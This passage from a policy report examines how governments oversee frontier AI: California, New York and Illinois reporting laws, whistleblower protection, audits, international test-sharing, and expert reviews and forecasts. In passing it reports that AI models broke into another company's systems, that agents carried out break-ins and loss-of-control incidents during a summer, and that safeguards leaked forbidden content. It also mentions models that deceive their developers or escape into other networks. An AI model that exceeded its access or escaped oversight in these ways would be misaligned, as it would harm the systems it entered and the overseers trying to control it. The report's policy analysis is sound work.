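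The first figures may come from Cal OES, which from 1 January 2027 must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later. Anonymising will be difficult because there are only a handful of large developers and their problems are often in the news. The office can avoid identifying anyone by being very general, but then legislators will learn little.

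A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies failed to report. The state needs another source of information inside the companies to tell these apart.

### Employees who report dangers

An employee who thinks her company has hidden an incident can report it, if she can do so without losing her job. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is posing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers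 must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

These protections are fairly strong, but the California Legislature limited them to the very few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming is probably not covered. The state's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law, but much of what could go wrong with a frontier model is legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of releasing, without warning anyone, a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, which would probably have broken no law.

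Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Eligibility is also limited to employees, which seems to exclude external testers, who may see a model's dangerous behaviour before most of the company's staff do. New York's law has no whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

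A federal bill would cover more. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced with support from both parties, would protect people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Older industries have precedents for this, including a railway safety law that protects employees who report hazardous conditions. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaches no EU law.

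Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest measure in this section for companies. An honest employer has to do little more than post a notice and maintain an internal reporting channel. The main cost is the occasional unfounded lawsuit from a former employee.

### Independent audits

Auditors can look for problems that no employee has reported. Winter and Bullock see audits as the next step once reporting duties are in place. An auditor would check both whether a company's policies are good enough and whether the company follows them. The second check is much easier, since the auditor can compare the company's actions with its written policies, but a company with weak policies could pass it every year.

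An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to get an annual outside audit of their compliance with their own safety rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law drops the audit requirement and requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. New York also removed audits from its bill during negotiations.

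Illinois has kept independent audits of safety compliance in its law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and otherwise has requirements similar to those of the other two states, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law may therefore show, up to three years earlier than California's drafters thought reasonable, whether there are enough competent auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have also promised to hire external auditors, but a later chief executive could drop that promise, whereas Illinois makes the audits a legal duty.

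### How heavy is the burden?

Winter and Bullock claim that measures of this kind impose only "negligible burdens" on companies. They describe the abandoned federal rule as requiring about five companies to send one email every few months. Writing an email takes almost no time, but the company must first do the tests and risk assessment, which require skilled people's time. The claim holds mainly because large developers were already doing most of this work. The Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though not all of them disclosed enough.

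Companies object more to the number of laws than to any single law. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the cost of fragmented regulation and asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly calls the New York law another unique state standard.

So far the differences between the state laws are modest. California and New York share their definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident, so one framework should satisfy both if it is detailed enough for New York. A large developer will send each state four summaries of internal-use risk a year, and could presumably send both states the same ones. It can meet both incident deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. New York also requires a registration statement every two years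 and a share of the office's running costs, and Illinois requires the audit, which is probably the most expensive item. Compliance would cost more if more states passed laws with different definitions.

Both laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule in place of its own, which would remove most of the duplication. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California would not be entitled to them, so it might no longer learn of incidents if it accepted the federal rule.

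By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California's SB 53 "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It proposed explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, when they might try to get past another organisation's security. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls this a change of emphasis, since the 2025 letter had not mentioned SB 53 by name. OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that its own models had broken into another company, so it had reason to repair its reputation. Still, it would be unlikely to ask for more duties if it found the existing ones expensive.

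Reporting duties have drawbacks besides the staff time they take. A summary of how a company's best unreleased model could cause a catastrophe is valuable to spies and criminals, and every office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Reporting duties can also discourage honest record-keeping. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that worries about how its findings will look may assess less or write more cautiously. The law limits this by requiring the company to describe in its framework how it assesses that risk, and then to follow the framework.

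This evidence suggests that the burden on large developers is small, though "negligible" is a slight overstatement when a law includes audits. The burden is also small compared with the potential value of good reporting. In the example at the start of this section, a duty that revealed half of the missed dangers would be worthwhile at any cost below 6, but one that revealed a tenth of them would be worthwhile only below 1.2. Lawmakers chose narrow definitions to limit the burden on companies, but those definitions may therefore have saved companies very little while removing much of the benefit.

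### Who reads the reports

Winter and Bullock would prefer states to require publication and the federal government to collect confidential reports. They argue that state governments generally lack the capacity to process detailed reports securely, and that such information would be of limited use to a single state. But the federal government does not require these reports, so for now a confidential report to a state is often the only one an American developer must make.

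California assigned the job of receiving these reports to its emergency office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The reporting page belongs to the office's Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff presumably know how to handle sensitive reports about computer systems. That experience is more useful for assessing a report about stolen weights than for judging whether a company has underestimated the chance that its model will deceive it. SB 53 sets aside no money for reading the reports and does not require the office to employ anyone who has worked on frontier models.

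New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is slightly more than Congress gave the federal testing centre for 2026. Large developers will also help fund the oversight office, which makes it less exposed to the budget politics that have kept the federal centre small. The office can fine these developers $1,000 a day if they fail to register, a trivial sum for companies of their size.

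Hiring has still taken time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law in March 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office that enforces it, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee in September: Marc Gilman, formerly the general counsel and compliance head of a software company. The financial regulator's existing staff, some of whom specialise in cybersecurity and AI, had already begun the work, and more full-time staff were to follow. The state has not disclosed how large the office will be.

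New York has been quicker to set up legal enforcement than technical review. The state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The unit can sue a company for filing a report late, but someone else will have to spot errors in reports filed on time. The state's best hope for that is a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. If the centre's staff can also see the confidential summaries, they could compare a company's account of a model with their own tests of it.

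According to Morrison Foerster, New York's office also has broad power to make rules and may impose reporting or publication requirements beyond those in the statute. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Department of Financial Services has already set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing, and officials who find that the summaries arrive too late or contain too little would have to ask the Legislature to change the law.

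## Sharing information between agencies and countries

A warning about an AI model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose California's emergency office learns from a company's confidential report that an unreleased model can break into hospital computer systems. Most officials who could help American hospitals work for federal agencies, and British hospitals probably run some of the same software. California is allowed to pass the report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and the law doesn't specify a recipient in Britain.

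Other obstacles are legal. Officials can show a classified test result only to people with a security clearance, which few hospital IT managers have. They can write an unclassified version, but doing so takes time, and the result may leave out details that a defender needs. A US official can also be prosecuted for disclosing a trade secret without authority, so an evaluator who finds a flaw in one company's model can't simply warn a rival whose model probably has the same flaw.

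AI companies could warn each other directly, but competitors who share information and coordinate their releases risk breaking competition law. Congress made an exception in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A finding that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen would probably fall outside that exception. Agencies also compete for money and influence, and an agency that shares its best information may lose its claim to be in charge.

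### Three American arrangements

The US government has tried to deal with these obstacles by bringing agencies together to test models, collecting reports of software flaws in one place, and planning a centre where companies can warn each other.

| | TRAINS Taskforce | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | AI information sharing and analysis centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends information | The federal testing centre and its partner agencies | Companies, researchers and agencies that find flaws | Operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and agencies |
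| What they send | Results of tests on AI models | Reports of software flaws, many of them found with AI | Warnings about AI-related security threats |
| Who receives it | National security agencies | The makers of the software, through existing disclosure channels | The other members |
| Status | Working since November 2024 | Receiving reports since July 2026 | Recommended in July 2025; progress since then is unclear |

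The TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) exists because no single agency has all the necessary knowledge. An engineer at CAISI, the federal testing centre, knows how to get a model to answer a question about nerve agents, but may need a chemist from a national laboratory to tell whether the answer would work. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

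A company gives CAISI a model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that experts from other agencies can then join the evaluation, in a classified setting if necessary, and that they regularly give feedback through the task force. CAISI's March 2026 slides (NIST, 2026) add that one goal is to pass the findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. This is a sensible way to share results despite classification, because the people who need them already have clearances and are more likely to trust a test they helped to run.

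The task force is less useful for warning anyone else. The recipients described in the slides don't include state health departments or water companies, so another agency would have to pass the warning on. The task force's position has also become uncertain. In May 2026 NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Four weeks later, President Trump's executive order left CAISI out of the new testing process. The NSA and CISA, which help run that process, belong to TRAINS and could share their results through it, but the order doesn't require them to.

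The same order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. It responds to the problem that AI can find flaws faster than people can sort through them. If twenty researchers use similar models to check the same program, they may report the same flaw twenty times.

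A report to Gold Eagle goes through roughly these steps:

1. Somebody finds a flaw, often with an AI model, and submits it.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks that the flaw is real, removes duplicates and helps to decide which reports are most urgent.
3. A report that meets the usual standards for disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, an older platform where the finder, the software's maker and a neutral coordinator can work together.
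4. The maker writes a fix, and the coordinator helps to time the public announcement.

National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that only the first part of this is new. VINCE has been in use since 2020, and the team at Carnegie Mellon University that runs it has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. It is reassuring that the later steps have been tested for years. But their age also gives some support to the experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), who think the government has oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

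Gold Eagle cannot make anyone fix a flaw, so its faster sorting will help only if the companies and volunteers who maintain the affected software can keep up. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA and the Treasury released the sorting software the following month. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes it as an additional reporting channel that leaves the older ones in place.

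Companies also had reason to hesitate before sending reports. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order did not address whether the public could obtain these reports under freedom of information law, or whether a regulator could use them against the company that sent them. The 2015 Act settles some of these questions, but when Gold Eagle opened, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so companies could not count on the same protection for anything they reported after that. A permanent law would cost the government very little and would probably increase sharing more than better software would.

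The planned AI information sharing and analysis centre would follow a model that banks have used since 1999, in which members of an industry warn each other about attacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security lead the centre, with help from CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Gold Eagle deals mostly with flaws that AI has helped to find in ordinary software, whereas the centre could cover threats to AI systems themselves, such as a new method of stealing model weights or hijacking an agent. Often only the company that has just suffered such an attack knows about it, and its competitors may be attacked next.

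### A network that learned to compare tests

Agencies in one country at least answer to the same president or prime minister, but sharing between countries depends on trust and on whether both measure the same thing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has spent most of its effort on measurement. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has no powers over companies or its own members.

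Before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried testing the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it made up facts that were not in a document it had been given. Anyone could download the model, so nobody had to negotiate for access. The institutes mainly wanted to find out whether they would get the same results when testing separately. They found that apparently minor choices, such as how they hosted the model or set up the test, could change the score.

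A government that receives another country's warning about a model needs to know how the model was tested. If the British institute reports that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the American one reports 25%, the gap could come from a difference in the model, the number of attempts or the instructions. Officials who don't know which may dismiss a real warning as a quirk of the test.

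A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also had to decide what counted as a safe answer, because a model might refuse a request and then give some of the forbidden information anyway, or answer partly in another language. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and they did not always agree. A laboratory that relied only on the AI grader could therefore wrongly report that a model was safe in a particular language.

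A third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents and covered leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks. Again, the test settings affected the results, because an agent allowed more steps or attempts will often succeed at a task it would otherwise have failed. The testers also had to read the records of what the agents did, because an agent can fail a hacking task through a fault in the test as well as a lack of skill.

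These exercises let countries divide the work of testing. Singapore does not need to employ Swahili speakers if Kenya does, and every member can use tests that others have translated and checked. The exercises showed that governments can compare their methods, but they used models that were already public, so they did not show whether governments would share an alarming result about a secret model.

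In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year, and describes the technical work fairly accurately. It may also have helped to keep the United States involved. One of CAISI's aims, according to its March 2026 slides, is to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. That aim is easier to reconcile with better measurement than with international safety rules. The drawback is that a network devoted to measurement is less obviously responsible for telling anyone what to do about a bad result.

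### When Washington asked to go first

Britain and the United States had gone further than the network as a whole. They agreed to work together on testing in April 2024, and late that year they jointly tested two models before release, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. Each country's institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared results. They used different sets of hacking challenges, and the Claude model did better than the best comparison model in the British tests but slightly worse in the American ones. A government that had seen only one of these results would have formed a more definite view of the model than the two together supported.

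The relationship continued under Trump. CAISI's March 2026 slides list AISI among the organisations with which it has a memorandum of understanding, the type of agreement that allows confidential sharing of test results. Six months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which summarises a Politico report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agreement between CAISI and AISI therefore did not stop a more senior US office from asking companies to delay AISI's access.

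An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Read literally, the policy delays Britain's access but does not deny it, which would explain how AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. The delay could still leave AISI no time to test a model before release, for example if US agencies take 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31.

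The request came at an awkward time for Britain, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week proposing that AISI take a leading part in global AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor criticised it, but said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

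On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which included no comment from the White House or the companies. Neither government has publicly explained the change, so it is hard to know whether British lobbying worked, US agencies finished their reviews or the administration changed its mind.

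The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it came around a release, when AISI's access is most valuable. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days before Politico's report, and ITPro linked the request to those models. The episode also showed that Britain can lose its access even if no company wants to withdraw it.

The United States would also lose something if the arrangement ended, because American officials have few better sources than AISI for checking their own small centre's results.

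### An alert channel with China

Neither China nor the United States will let the other test its best unreleased models, but they can still warn each other when something goes wrong. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had discussed AI during trade talks a few days before the announcement.

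Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but press accounts do not describe a separate session of the officials' dialogue or any progress on the alert channel. Whether the November exchange took place therefore depends on whether the presidents' meeting counts as one. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the meeting, planned for Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

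Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent has led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. A finance ministry can open such talks, but it would need technical help to assess a message that a Chinese AI agent had escaped into American networks.

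VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports what several specialists think a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they share it, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thinks an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

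Domestic reporting on the American side is incomplete. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but an announcement alone does not create a legal duty, and the state laws that do create one use narrow definitions. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese website without causing much damage, its developer might never report it to any American official.

Even a well-designed channel can fail when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support, though talking could still help both governments understand the risks. A narrow channel may therefore be the best available design. An alert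 that certain traffic comes from a malfunctioning agent and is being stopped would reveal little about a model's abilities, and it could prevent the other side from treating an accident as an attack.

### How much to share

The worked example from the first section can show what a partner's results might be worth. Suppose a government laboratory notices 60% of real dangers in time, and a foreign laboratory does equally well. If the dangers one misses are independent of those the other misses, together they notice 84%, which saves the government 7.2, more than three times the cost of its capacity. In practice they would miss many of the same dangers, because they test the same models with similar methods. If the partner catches only a quarter of what the first laboratory misses, the combined rate is 70% and the saving is 3. So partners gain more from sharing when their tests differ, if they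 understand the differences well enough to interpret each other's scores.

Developers may also be less willing to show AISI a flaw if they expect the details to reach ten governments. In the less favourable case above, sharing stops being worthwhile once this reluctance cuts the first laboratory's own detection rate from 60% to below about 47%. That would take a fairly large loss of trust, but a single leak might cause it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

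Governments can avoid much of this by sharing different information with each recipient. The foreign partner usually needs to know how serious the danger is and how the test worked, the software's maker needs to know the exact flaw, and a hospital needs to know what to install and how soon. VINCE already works this way for ordinary software flaws, letting those who can fix a problem discuss it before the public learns of it.

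Dependence on another country's permission is harder to remove. Britain cannot prevent an American president from asking American companies to wait, but it could seek a written understanding that lets US agencies test first while guaranteeing AISI a minimum number of days before release. It can also keep testing downloadable models and those made outside the United States. Downloadable models trail closed ones by months in hacking ability, so if American access ended completely, Britain could still learn from testing them roughly what closed models could do earlier in the year.

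## Evidence reviews and forecasts for policymakers

A minister who wants to know how dangerous frontier models are could start with AISI's measurements, the companies' system cards and the joint tests that countries have run. Some of these findings conflict, and most come from specialists writing for other specialists. For something more usable, governments can draw on experts' reasoning in two main ways. They can ask a group of experts to review the evidence and explain what it supports, or ask many experts for probabilities and later check how accurate the forecasts were.

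### A review that 29 countries advise on

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. The second edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

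A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a full draft then goes to an advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. According to a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The nominees give technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary line by line. Because governments do not approve the AI text, they cannot delete awkward findings, but they also have not agreed to the findings. China is among the 29 countries, but the United States, which has the most power over the leading developers, is not, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reviewed the draft.

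As a rule, the writers make no policy recommendations. They describe which safeguards exist and how well they work, and leave the choice to governments. This probably helps explain why nominees from China, Britain, India and Saudi Arabia could advise on a single text, since their governments would be unlikely to agree on a law. The chair said in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that policymakers are responsible for acting. But the writers do call planning for several scenarios "essential", and they want regulators to consider rules that can adapt to changes in the rate of progress, which is close to Winter and Bullock's position.

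Evidence reviews are meant to help governments with what has been called the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench a measure that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma restated as a problem of evidence. The dilemma is slightly overstated, because weak evidence can justify a modest measure without justifying a drastic one. In 2025, for example, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

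A review of published research can stop officials from overreacting to a weak study or explaining away a strong one, though it won't discover a new danger. In the worked example from the first section, false alarms cost 2.4 when a government overreacts in a tenth of safe cases. A review that halved the number of false alarms would save 1.2, more than half the cost of the whole capacity.

### Confidence, disagreement and the year 2030

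The writers convey confidence mostly by describing the kind of evidence behind a claim. They consider the evidence on cybersecurity weaknesses and harm from AI-generated media robust, while claims about future systems depend on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Unlike the climate panel, they don't attach numbers to words such as "likely", but they give a range where they can. For example, algorithms have probably become about three times more efficient each year, but the data are consistent with anything from two to six times. After two years, the same task would need a quarter of the original computation at the low end of that range and a thirty-sixth at the high end. This matters for any law that covers models based on how much computation was used to train them.

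They deliberately leave a wide range of outcomes open for 2030. They think the computation used to train the largest models could keep growing at its recent pace until around then, when training such a model could use about 3,000 times more computation than today. But the next generation of training runs may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each, and companies may stop paying if revenue disappoints. Working with the OECD, they set out four outcomes they consider plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make too many mistakes to work without close supervision. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

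The OECD does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. A minister can use them to reject advice that assumes a single future, but not to decide which future deserves the most money. The OECD paper does cite a pilot study with probabilities for one route to the fastest outcome. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8%.

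### How a yearly review ages

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It reports that AI agents succeed about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person half an hour, and that the length of task they can complete this reliably has doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would reach three hours around the middle of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, three months after the review came out.

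After the first edition, in January 2025, the writers published two shorter updates, one in October on capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. In an article about the October update, they argued that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The November update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. But both updates appeared in the four months before the new edition, and none seems to have followed in the ten months since that edition, a period that included the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

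In February the writers judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In October a European panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The February judgement may still be right under that strict definition, but a minister who had read only that summary would have been poorly prepared for the events of that summer.

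### Two official panels

That European panel advises on the AI Act and, unlike the review's writers, can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Article 90 of the Act allows an alert when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but doesn't have to.

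| | International AI Safety Report | EU Scientific Panel | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Over 100 contributors | 60 members | 40 members |
| Main output | Yearly review | Advice and qualified alerts | Yearly report |
| Audience | Governments in general | AI Office and national authorities | UN member states |
| Possible legal consequence | None | The Commission may investigate after an alert | None |

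There is no public record of a qualified alert, and the panel's page on the European Commission's website, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none. It records the special meeting on 9 October, which also covered the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. An alert would be a natural next step if the panel thought a particular model was dangerous, but the page does not give the meeting's outcome.

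The panel started late. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year, until its own investigative powers began in August 2026. Applications to join the panel closed in mid-September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). So for ten of those twelve months, nobody could issue an alert. This delay occurred even though the law already existed and the work was only part-time, which supports Winter and Bullock's claim that capacity takes longer to build than governments expect.

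The UN's panel has a wider membership and less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel's first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva, and the members had less than five months to produce it.

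UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary, reports the finding that the companies developing AI do many of the safety assessments themselves, and that stronger independent evaluation and common standards are needed. This finding is closer to a recommendation than most of what Bengio's team wrote. The UN report may be most useful to countries with no testing laboratory and little influence over the companies. It is less likely to persuade the American government, which opposed the panel's appointment.

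Agreement between these bodies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio is a member of the European panel, and its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

### Asking experts for probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, surveys many of the same people repeatedly to see how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents early results. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and FRI also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity in 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

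In April and May 2026, FRI asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039. Superforecasters expect it in 2047.

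Headlines tend to omit that the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes it arrives this century. The experts give only an 80% chance to that, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

### Scoring one forecast

A survey in late 2025 asked the panel to forecast the best score any model would achieve in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming puzzles. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model therefore reached the level forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

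The simplest score is the distance between forecast and result, here at least 19 percentage points. That tests only the middle of a forecast. A forecaster can also name a level that the result has a 90% chance of staying below, and a standard rule called quantile loss tests that level too. Write q for the stated chance, f for the forecast and y for the result. The penalty is

q(y − f) if the result is above the forecast, and (1 − q)(f − y) if it is below

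Two hypothetical experts both give 14% as their median (q = 0.5), but one puts the 90% level at 25% and the other at 40%. If the result is 33%, each receives a penalty of 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 for the median. For the 90% level, the first receives a penalty of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the second only 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The second expert does better because she allowed for a much higher result.

One forecast that turned out too low proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time. A reader also pointed out in a comment under FRI's article that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

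Still, the forecasts tend to be too low. In an earlier study, FRI found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. If the four questions were unrelated and the medians well calibrated, all four medians would be too low only one time in 16. But the questions are related, because a single advance can raise every score, so the evidence of underestimation is weaker than those odds imply. FRI nevertheless concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

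The METR measurement also suggests that expert forecasts may be too slow. In the spring survey, the median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a figure of just over three hours. The same experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, but even at the slow doubling time of seven months, AI would reach that length in early 2027.

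A government can use an error like this without knowing its cause. If experts have repeatedly dated milestones too late, a ministry can plan around the date by which they gave a milestone a 25% chance of happening, instead of their median date. For AGI, that means 2039 instead of 2050. The ministry can also check whether a correction would change its decision. In the worked example, a strict rule becomes the better choice once the danger is more than 35% likely, so a minister who hears 30% from experts who usually guess low should consider the rule more seriously. Governments can't apply the correction mechanically, though, because people who underestimate how well AI will score on tests may still expect those abilities to cause harm sooner than they do.

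### 2050 or 2027

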